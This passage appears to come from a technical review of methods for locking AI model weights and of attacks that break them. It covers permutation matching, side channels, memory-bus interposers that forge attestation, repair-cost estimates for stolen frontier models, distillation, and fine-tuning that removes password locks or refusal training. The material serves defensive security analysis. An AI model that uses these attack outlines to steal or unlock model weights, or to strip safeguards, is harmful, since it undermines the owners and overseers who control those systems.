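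Column mixing on its own would probably not be enough. A mixed column would often still resemble two of the public columns much more than any others, so a thief could look for the best pair instead of the best single match. The proposed lock therefore mixes the rows in the same way:

$$\widetilde W = M_X^{-1}(W + L + S)\,M_W$$

$M_W$ mixes the columns, and $M_X^{-1}$ mixes the rows. To cancel the row mixing, the TEE multiplies the input by $M_X$ before sending it to the GPU.

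Against this lock, Collapse produced models with an average accuracy of 62.23% over nine combinations of model and task, almost exactly the black-box baseline. But the results varied widely. On CIFAR-100, the thief's ViT-Base reached 53.40%, well below the black-box attacker's 68.44%. On film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the thief reached 66.94%, compared with 51.17% for the black-box attacker. Some of this variation may be chance, but the locked weights seem to have helped the thief in the Qwen test.

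The mixing lock took about as long to run as ArrowCloak. In the prototype, one BERT-Base block with 768 tokens took 903 milliseconds with the mixing lock and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU computation took about 5 milliseconds, and locking, unlocking and moving data took nearly all the rest.

Zhou and colleagues didn't adapt Collapse to the new lock, which removes the weakness that Collapse exploits, the separation between columns. The attack's failure is therefore weak evidence that the lock is secure. ArrowCloak also did well against ArrowMatch, the attack it was meant to stop.

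There is also reason to expect better attacks, because a thief with the public ancestor has far more clues than unknowns. For a 768-by-768 matrix, the two mixing matrices together contain only 3,072 nonzero numbers, and the thief knows the approximate values of all 589,824 private weights. Finding the secret pairs may still be difficult.

GroupCover, an earlier lock that mixes larger groups of columns, leaks part of its secret in another way. It groups columns by how far apart they are. Zhou and colleagues point out that these distances are often similar in the public model, so a thief may be able to use that model to guess which columns belong together.

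### MirageNet

*MirageNet* describes ConvShatter, a lock for image networks that masks the real filters with random ones. For each layer, the owner generates several random filters, combines some of them in secret proportions and subtracts the result from every real filter. The file contains both the altered filters and the random ones, including some decoys that the TEE never uses. The owner also reorders the channels. When the model runs, the GPU applies all the filters, and the TEE adds the secret combination back.

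In tests on four small image networks, a thief with some of the training data averaged 0.56 times the black-box baseline against the locked networks, 1.14 times against GroupCover, and 2.6 times against networks with no protection. The locked networks ran at about 71% of the speed of the comparison system, while GroupCover ran at 56%. The paper's abstract still contains a note to fill in the overhead figure, so these numbers deserve some caution.

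The published algorithm also has an obvious weakness, because it subtracts the same combination from every filter in a layer. If two filters have the weights 5 and 8 in the same place and the owner subtracts 100 from both, they become −95 and −92, which still differ by 3. A thief could therefore avoid the mask by comparing the differences between filters with those in a public model, but would still have to identify the decoys and undo the reordering. The tests included direct comparisons of filters with public ones but not comparisons of differences. A score of 0.56 is also well below what the thief could have achieved by ignoring the stolen weights, so it mainly shows that this particular attack worked badly.

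### MOSAIC

MOSAIC, whose designers criticised ArrowCloak's use of LWE, adds a little random noise to a low-rank mask. According to Cohen and colleagues, the result is computationally secure, meaning that its protection relies on some problem being too hard to solve in practice. With the noise added, the complete mask no longer has to be low-rank, so a thief can't simply find a few directions and remove them. LWE problems also combine a low-rank matrix with small random errors, so this is a more natural use of LWE than ArrowCloak's.

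The TEE can quickly subtract the low-rank part but not the noise, so the answers are only approximately right.

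## Protecting the key

Every lock that relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) assumes that the key stays inside it. The attacks on permuted and masked weights target the weights without taking the key from the TEE. Stealing the key could be simpler, because a stolen key works equally well against strong and weak locks, and it also decrypts an encrypted file.

### How a key reaches a machine

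An owner can't put the key in the software that a customer installs, since the customer could read it there. The owner has to send it later, after checking that the machine will protect it. This check is called remote attestation. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software in its TEE and signs it with a built-in key that the manufacturer has certified. The *AMD GPZ Technical Report* (2022), a Google review of AMD's TEE for servers, describes the usual order of events:

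1. The owner starts a small loader program in the TEE. The loader contains no secrets.
2. The processor signs a report on what it has loaded.
3. The owner, or an automatic key release service, checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the report shows the right program and settings.
4. The service sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If an approved program has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the release service will still send it the key. Whoever controls the release service can also get the key without attacking any hardware. An employee who can edit the list of approved programs, or an intruder with that employee's login, could add a program that prints the key. An owner can make this harder by requiring several people to approve each change to the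 list.

An owner who rents machines also depends on the cloud company to offer attestation and to run the parts of the system that attestation doesn't cover. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of AI services and found that customers can't, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. A model owner is in much the same position with a cloud company.

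### GPUs with built-in protection

Nvidia extended TEEs to GPUs in 2023 with its Hopper-generation H100. The GPU works with a TEE on the main processor that protects a whole virtual machine. The two chips encrypt everything that passes between them, and the GPU blocks outside access to its memory.

Protected GPUs remove much of the reason for partial schemes. TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak and similar schemes disguise the weights because the fast chip is exposed. With a protected GPU, the owner can encrypt the whole file and release the key after attestation, and the GPU then multiplies by the original weights. If the protection holds, even the person running the machine has only black-box access, and there are no disguised matrices to compare with a public model. Partial schemes are still relevant to phones and to GPUs that lack this protection.

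The best-known speed measurements come from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024). Confidential computing slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and hardly slowed the largest model tested. But in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) measured much larger slowdowns on an H100 that kept swapping models in and out of memory, because the GPU had to decrypt each model as it loaded.

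Two studies of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, seem at first to disagree. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1% to 3% on the B200, while *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports 13% to 27% on the B300.

| Study | GPU | Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama-3.1-8B, one request at a time | 6.9% |
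| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama-3.1-70B, compressed | About zero |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, one request at a time | 8.8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31% to 41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Language models, well-configured software | 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Language models, standard software | 30% to 40% |
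| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10% to 13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Language models, various settings | 13% to 27% |

Most of the difference comes from the software. Both studies find that the GPU calculates at nearly full speed and that the delays come from its connection to the main processor. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds to send the GPU one instruction with protection on, compared with 3.45 without. Producing a token can take hundreds of these instructions. In a test with about 181 per token, protection made each token take 2.41 times as long. When the program recorded all the instructions in advance and sent them as one batch, each token took only 1.04 times as long.

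Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single scheduling option. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-weight model from 287 seconds to 8.4 by moving the data through several connections at once. The delay per instruction matters more as GPUs get faster; for example, the same software lost about 10% of its speed on a slower Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300.

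Most of these researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, but they publish unfavourable results as well as favourable ones. An owner who is prepared to tune the software can probably expect a small loss of performance. This makes protection practical for many data centres, which it was not when a TEE meant running the model on the main processor.

Large models need several GPUs, which complicates attestation. On the B300, a customer can rent a protected group of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The cloud company runs the program that connects them, and Yin and Wang found that the customer can't yet verify that program or its settings through attestation. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a full rack, but according to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), traffic between racks is still outside it.

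### Scattering weights in GPU memory

The sources disagree about whether a protected GPU encrypts its own memory. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted there, but Yin and Wang and Jain and colleagues say that the GPU only controls who can read the memory. The second account is more convincing because both papers cite a separate analysis of Nvidia's design, while Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not examine security. Someone who got past the access controls, for instance by probing the hardware, would therefore find the original weights.

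CloakLM tries to make such a copy hard to use. It is meant for an owner who trusts the software on the server but not the surrounding hardware or neighbouring machines. Jain and colleagues describe two earlier attacks under these conditions. Hermes reconstructs a network from the traffic between the main processor and the GPU, and TunnelS copies the GPU's memory through a modified driver. Both attacks yield long runs of unlabelled bytes, but standard software stores each layer in one piece and in order, so the layers are easy to identify.

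CloakLM loads the layers in a random order, scatters their contents over the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte pages, and fills the connection with meaningless traffic to slow down copying. The GPU still finds the right pages through its address table. In Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, the share of memory laid out in continuous runs fell from 91% to 2%.

To test CloakLM, Jain and colleagues copied the GPU's memory and tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in that time with it. Scattering the pages had no measurable effect on the speed of answers, but the extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte.

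The page order works like a permutation key and has the same weakness. Each page holds around a million 16-bit weights in their original sequence, so if the stolen model was derived from a public one, a thief could match its pages to the public weights, as ArrowMatch does with columns. A 64-megabyte model fills only 32 pages, so matching them would take about a thousand comparisons. The published tests don't include this attack.

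Jain and colleagues describe CloakLM's goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and they don't try to stop anyone who controls the server's operating system. CloakLM is most useful as an extra obstacle on a protected GPU, or as a cheap one where no such GPU is available. It would do little against a customer who runs the model on their own machine.

### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended clue about a secret calculation, such as its timing or the pattern of its memory use. Recent server TEEs have one because of how they encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same. An observer can't read the data directly but can see repetitions, and can sometimes build a dictionary of encrypted values with known meanings. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers didn't have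 this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes. The newer design raised the limit to a terabyte.

HyperTheft, an attack from 2024, used such repetitions to extract model weights, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

TDXRay, a more recent set of tools, lets a server's operator trace which memory addresses a protected Intel virtual machine uses. Ordinary matrix multiplication uses the same addresses whatever the weights are, so a trace probably reveals more about the architecture than about the weights. A secret order is more exposed. TransLinkGuard's TEE has to copy numbers into new positions according to the key, so the sequence of addresses depends on the key unless the programmer takes care to prevent this. In its response to the research, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD describes side channels of this type as known and outside what its own TEE is meant to prevent. It advises programmers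 to use constant-time methods, which are designed so that timing and memory access don't depend on secrets.

Fabricked, an April 2026 attack on AMD servers, relies on control of the motherboard's firmware, the software that starts the machine, rather than on such clues. It needs no physical access. A malicious cloud company could use it to read protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* points out that AMD's security model treats this firmware as untrusted. The attack therefore broke a protection AMD had promised.

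### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that let people with physical access to a server defeat its trusted execution environment (TEE) with cheap equipment. Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Requirements | Equipment | Servers affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
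| Battering RAM | Physical access | Under €50 | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Physical access | At most $1,000 | Intel, with DDR4 memory | Theft of attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, with newer DDR5 memory | Theft of attestation keys from Intel chips and of signing keys from a protected AMD machine |

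Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work had estimated that the equipment for this kind of attack cost about $170,000. Neither Battering RAM nor WireTap relies on a software bug (Keysight, 2025). TEE.fail takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says that the attack leaves no trace, and gives maintenance staff and government surveillance as examples of how an attacker might reach a motherboard.

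A stolen attestation key is worse for model owners than a leak of one machine's memory. With an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports stating that any program on any computer was running in a genuine TEE. A release service that accepts every genuine Intel chip would send the model's key to an unprotected machine on the strength of such a report. The attestation key can come from any suitable server, so the attacker doesn't need physical access to the owner's servers.

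Protected GPUs didn't prevent this. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running a language-model application with no protection. They tested the attack with dstack, the Phala Network software that Yin and Wang used in their speed measurements.

The best available remedy is to restrict where keys go. A release service can keep a list of individual processors in guarded buildings and refuse to send keys to any others. Chuang and colleagues report that several TEE projects are adopting such lists or checks of a machine's location. This suits a company that runs its model in a few data centres, but it can't help an owner whose customers keep the machines themselves.

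### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs were never meant to stop these attacks. Intel (2025) cites its 2021 paper, which says that Intel's memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and doesn't stop them from altering or replaying data. Intel doesn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of security flaws. An optional integrity check on newer Xeon processors offers some extra protection against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the newest attack doesn't change the company's position.

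AMD doesn't plan to fix the problem either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It gave the KU Leuven researchers the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. But AMD does sometimes go beyond its promises. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that also requires physical access. Firmware updates could fix that flaw, whereas Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

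Intel and AMD say they don't protect against physical attacks. That position is defensible for cloud computing, where guards and cameras can keep strangers away from the servers. But Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticizes companies that build on these chips for exaggerating the protection they offer, and key locks can easily be oversold in the same way. A customer who holds the server has physical access to it, so a model owner who puts a key there is relying on protection that the manufacturers say they don't provide.

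These attacks used servers with removable memory modules. Phone memory is usually soldered in place, which makes an interposer much harder to fit, so the results don't carry over directly to TrustZone.

### Locks built into the chip

An owner could also put the key in the circuits that run the model. HPNN, the 2020 lock that Alam and Mukhopadhyay compared with Deep-Lock, gives each protected neuron one key bit. If the neuron's incoming total is $z$ and its key bit is $k$, the chip calculates

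$$f\big((-1)^k z\big),$$

where $f$ is the usual nonlinear function. A key bit of 1 flips the sign, so a total of 3 becomes −3, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero then gives 0. The owner trains the network with these flips in place. On a chip with the wrong key, some neurons turn off when they should be on, and others do the reverse.

This works poorly on large language models, which can tolerate a lot of random damage. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, therefore choose the neurons much more carefully and lock a finished model, with no retraining:

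1. Run random inputs through the model and find outliers, features whose values are unusually large. A few of these have a disproportionate effect on the answers.
2. In one feed-forward block, select the neurons that contribute most to the outliers.
3. Mix the selected neurons' outputs with a fixed rotation, so that no small group of them matters much more than the others.
4. Put the mixed outputs in a secret order within groups of 16, and rearrange the next matrix to match.

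The locked block calculates

$$Y = \sigma(X\widetilde W_{\text{up}})\, R\, K\, \widetilde W_{\text{down}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, $R$ is the rotation and $K$ is the secret reordering. The two matrices with tildes are in the published file. A small circuit at the output of the chip's multiplication unit applies $K$.

The circuit sends each group of 16 numbers through 56 switches, and each switch either swaps two numbers or lets them pass, depending on one key bit. A lock on 2,048 neurons has 128 such groups, so its key has $128 \cdot 56 = 7{,}168$ bits. Li and colleagues report that the circuit adds less than 0.1% to the model's arithmetic. Different switch settings can produce the same order, so there are fewer than $2^{7{,}168}$ different locks, but still far too many to search.

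LLA was tested on four language models with four or eight billion weights. Wrong keys made all four useless in every configuration, while wrong keys under HPNN usually reduced performance only slightly. The tests also included two kinds of attack meant to find the key. A genetic attack repeatedly altered and combined the best guesses, while a gradient attack adjusted an approximate key to reduce the model's errors. In the stronger versions, the attacker could compare the results with answers from an unlocked copy.

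The gradient attack worked better, but it never put more than 86% of the neurons in the right place when LLA protected 256 of them, or more than 38% when LLA protected 8,192. When HPNN's sign flips replaced the reordering, the same attack found the entire key for one of the models.

Each attack had only two hours on a single workstation GPU, which is little computing time for stealing a valuable model. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a thief with enough computing power could train a replacement for the whole locked block. If the model was built from a public one, the thief may not need to train a replacement. All the key bits are in a single block, so the thief could copy that block from the public model and keep the privately trained versions of the others. Zhang and colleagues filled in hidden layers this way, and the LLA tests don't cover this attack.

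LLA also assumes that nobody can read the key from the chip. Designers can make the key difficult to read, for example with tamper-resistant memory or circuits that derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences. But the published file fits only one secret order, so every chip that runs it must apply the same one. Someone who extracts that order from a single chip can unlock every copy of the file.

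## Whether the results carry over to frontier models

Most of the attacks described so far broke locks on small models, and many needed a public relative of the stolen model. Frontier models, the most capable models from leading laboratories, are far larger and usually have no public relative. If a state or a well-funded criminal group stole a frontier model's locked weights, several of the best attacks would fail. Others would still work, and the thief might have thousands of GPUs and a way into the data centre that holds the key.

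### Small models and large ones

*Preventing AI Misuse*, an Effective Altruism Forum review of four early locks, notes that such research mostly used small image models and small pictures. One of the four, AdvParams, changed only 23 to 48 weights in each network and cut accuracy by more than 80%. Later researchers moved to language models, but not very large ones. The biggest model that ArrowMatch unlocked has 1.5 billion weights. Cedar, the password-locked model that a single correct solution unlocked, has 70 billion.

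Larger models seem harder to lock. Large language models tolerate a lot of random damage, so a few dozen altered weights may do much less harm than they did in AdvParams' small networks. With some locks, such as DLR-Lock, the customer also loses more accuracy as the model grows.

Attacking a frontier-scale model mainly takes more time. The best measurements at this scale come from Saini and colleagues, whose attack on reused noise took 100.7 minutes per layer at the dimensions of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Attacking all 126 layers would take just under nine days, which is short compared with the months it took to train the model. The same attack takes about three hours for Llama-3-8B.

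### Attacks that need a public ancestor

Matching the directions of columns or rows requires a public model to compare them with. If a permuted frontier model has no public ancestor, a thief can't use this method to recover the order of the thousands of columns in each matrix. The thief also can't fill in withheld layers or patterns from a public copy, the first step in most attacks on partly hidden models.

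| Attack | What the thief needs | Without a public ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Matching directions | Locked file and ancestor | Fails |
| Filling in hidden layers | Exposed layers, ancestor and some answers | The thief has to train the missing layers from scratch |
| Combining differently locked copies | At least four copies, and an ancestor for the last step | Removes low-rank masks, but leaves the order and scaling unknown |
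| Exploiting reused noise | A running device | Works |
| Fine-tuning away a password | Locked file and a few correct answers | Works |

The attack on reused noise requires control of a device that runs the locked model, and a frontier model may well end up on such a device. Saini and colleagues note that some companies want to run models on their own premises to keep their data private, and that cars and robots can't always wait for a distant server.

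A lock that permutes or masks a frontier model may therefore be much safer against a file thief than the published results suggest. However, researchers have had little reason to look for attacks that work without an ancestor, because matching was so easy with one, while a state that had stolen a very valuable model would have a good reason to look for them.

Having no ancestor model available to the thief makes password locks almost no safer, because the ability is still in the stolen file and the thief needs only examples that bring it out. Locks that withhold part of the model benefit the most, because a thief without a related model must retrain the missing part.

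### Earlier models from the same developer

A laboratory may have, on its own servers, an earlier model from which its newest one was trained. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it learns to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as an assistant. A laboratory can repeat the second stage from the same pretrained model, and the resulting models would be closely related.

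There is some indirect evidence that laboratories build more than one model from the same base. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The similar losses are consistent with a shared base but don't prove it, because two separate pretraining runs can reach the same loss with completely different weights.

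If two releases do share a base, a thief who has the older one can use it to unlock the newer one. The thief might have stolen the older model before the owner began locking its models, or might find an old copy on a backup server. An owner who relies on a permutation lock should therefore guard old copies, including those from partway through training, as carefully as the latest model. It isn't clear how well matching would work between such copies, because the published attacks used models that had been fairly lightly fine-tuned, and months of reinforcement learning might move the weights further.

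An open model from the same developer is less useful to a thief if it comes from a separate training run. Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but a model of a different size generally has matrices of different dimensions, so a thief can't directly compare their columns. ArrowRevelio's failure with an unrelated GPT-2 model showed that matching dimensions aren't enough either.

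The same applies to a model that another company has trained to imitate the stolen model's answers. The two may behave alike, but the imitation started from different weights, so its internal features will be in a different order and probably won't match the stolen model's one to one.

### The key in the data centre

Laboratories mostly protect their best models by keeping them on servers and selling access to the outputs. These servers often belong to cloud providers, and Jain and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies that give up physical control of the hardware in this way. A finished model stays unchanged in GPU memory through millions of requests, which gives an intruder plenty of time to copy it. During training, the weights keep changing and stay within a few closely managed clusters.

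A commenter on *Preventing AI Misuse* asks how any of these locks is better than encrypting the weights when they aren't in use. In both cases the key has to be on the machine, where by default a user could read it. The commenter suggests running the whole model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), but adds that nobody should rely on a TEE for protection against a state.

This objection is hard to answer in a data centre. A lock helps against an intruder who can read the GPU's memory but can't reach the TEE on the main processor. A confidential GPU offers similar protection without relying on a disguise that an attacker could break. A lock could still be useful on hardware that lacks this feature. Jain and colleagues write that most models run without confidential computing because of slowdowns of about 10% to 20%, but well-configured software can now make the slowdown much smaller.

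RAND's 2024 study recommends protecting weights with confidential computing while they are in use, keeping fewer copies of them, and giving fewer people access to them. No leading laboratory seems to have said publicly that it uses a key lock, although a company that used one might not disclose it.

For frontier models, a laboratory's general security matters more than the design of any lock. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of December 4, in which two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. A company at the third level can keep out criminal groups without state backing. The fourth and fifth levels are for defence against states.

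Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own risk report from August comes to a similar conclusion. The report describes sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards, and adds that no other frontier developer can stop them either.

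A short key is easier to guard than terabytes of weights, but this helps only if the owner keeps the systems that guard the key separate from those that handle the weights. If the same administrator's login opens both, a thief who steals that login gets both the key and the weights.

A thief might also copy encrypted weights now and decrypt them later. Faisal reports that on December 2 the US National Security Agency called recent undisclosed discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Eight large technology companies urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which mainly replaces the methods used to exchange keys and sign messages. If a thief recorded a model's encrypted key as it was sent to a server, and that encryption was later broken, the thief could decrypt the stolen weights. The delay would still help the owner, because a model loses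 much of its value as newer ones appear.

These discoveries should also make owners wary of informal locks. If AI companies can find weaknesses in cryptography that specialists have studied for years, they or their rivals could probably find them in a matrix-shuffling scheme that a few researchers designed and tested in a year.

### What a repair might cost

A well-funded thief will compare the cost of repairing a locked model with the cost of training a new one. The following example is only an illustration:

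- Training the stolen model took $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations.
- Repairing it takes 1% as many, or $10^{24}$.
- The thief has 1,000 chips, each of which sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second.
- A chip costs $2 an hour to rent.

Together the chips do $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second, so the repair takes

$$\frac{10^{24}}{4 \times 10^{17}} = 2.5 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}.$$

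Training an equal model from scratch takes 100 times as long, or nearly eight years. The rent is about $1.4 million for the repair and $139 million for the training. For a state, such a lock would delay use of the model by a month and add a small sum to the cost of the theft.

The outcome depends heavily on how much repair the lock requires and how many chips the thief has:

| Work | Operations | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
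|---|---|---|---|
| Repair at 0.01% of training | $10^{22}$ | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| Repair at 1% | $10^{24}$ | 29 days | 7 hours |
| Repair at 10% | $10^{25}$ | 289 days | 3 days |
| Training from scratch | $10^{26}$ | 7.9 years | 29 days |

The figure of $10^{26}$ is roughly right for a current model, and perhaps a little high. Laboratories usually keep this number secret, but IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 took less, some of them clearly less. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the company's strongest models to have taken more.

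If a model took only $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, the thief's 1,000 chips could train an equal one in about 19 months, assuming the thief trains as efficiently as the laboratory. But McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more computation, and a thief who steals only the weights doesn't get those algorithms. Such a thief might need far more computation than the owner used, or might not be able to train an equal model at all. Stolen weights can therefore be worth more than the computation that went into them, and a lock has to be correspondingly harder to undo.

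The 1% is a guess, since nobody seems to have published a full repair of a locked frontier model. The closest evidence is an attack that used $7.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations to turn a DLR-locked model with 0.6 billion weights back into an ordinary one. A model with 600 billion weights would need about 1,000 times as many operations if the amount of training text stayed the same. The thief's 1,000 chips could do that in just over five hours. If the larger model also needed 100 times as much text, the repair would take about three weeks, or 0.75% of the training computation in the example. The small model was still improving when the experiment stopped, so a complete repair would take longer.

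For the broken permutation and mask locks, 1% is far too high. ArrowRevelio unlocked BERT-Base in seconds. Its attack on the largest Llama model would take nine days, mostly because a single program would work through the layers one at a time. These attacks calculate the secret instead of retraining the model, so the compute they need has little to do with the compute used for training. A lock can force a thief into an expensive repair only if no such shortcut exists.

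Getting the right data may be a bigger problem for the thief than computation. Repairing a model by training it takes suitable data, and a laboratory's reinforcement learning uses large collections of tasks and automatic graders that the thief may not have. The thief could get some of what is missing by sending questions to the public version of the same model.

### Imitation through queries

Rivals can copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights. They send it large numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models since at least late 2024. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026),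 they put the total at billions of tokens from millions of requests.

According to the advisory, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and hid the origin of their requests by sending them through middlemen called "transfer stations". If one route was blocked, their software switched to another. They also collected the models' written reasoning, which probably makes imitation more efficient, just as training on worked solutions unlocked password-locked models with far fewer examples than training on single-letter exam answers did.

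According to the agencies, distillation greatly shortened development and reduced its cost. They say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies don't say how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation, which an owner would need to know to judge the damage.

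A key lock does not stop distillation, because the imitators query the unlocked model like any other customer. Distillation also raises the black-box baseline, which is how well an attacker can do without the weights. If a rival can come close to a model by querying it, stealing the weights gains the rival less, so a lock that protects them is less useful.

Stealing the weights still has large advantages over imitating the model. An imitator needs a capable base model and the computation to train it, and the copy may lack abilities that the questions didn't cover. Someone with working weights has the whole model immediately and can run it privately, study it and retrain it.

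Owners can also respond to distillation while it happens. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to share information about suspicious traffic, and to subtly change the model's answers when they suspect distillation. The owner can do none of this once a thief has a working copy of the weights.

The two methods also work well together. A thief whose locked file lacks 5% of its weights can query the public model and train the missing weights on its answers. The other 95% give the thief a head start over someone who has only the answers. An owner who discovers a theft should therefore watch the public service closely for anyone collecting answers in bulk.

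### Training a model to refuse thieves

An owner could instead train a model to refuse to work for anyone who has stolen it. The model would then have to judge whether it had been stolen from its prompt and surroundings, both of which a thief controls. It might also refuse honest customers whose requests looked suspicious. A lock needs no such judgement, because the calculation or the trained response depends on the key, but the owner has to keep that key secret, whereas trained refusal has no key to leak. Further training can undo either defence, as attacks on password locks and on models trained to refuse harmful requests have shown. *Preventing AI Misuse* raises the possibility of a model that stops and asks for human feedback when someone enters the wrong key, but a thief could try to train that response away too.
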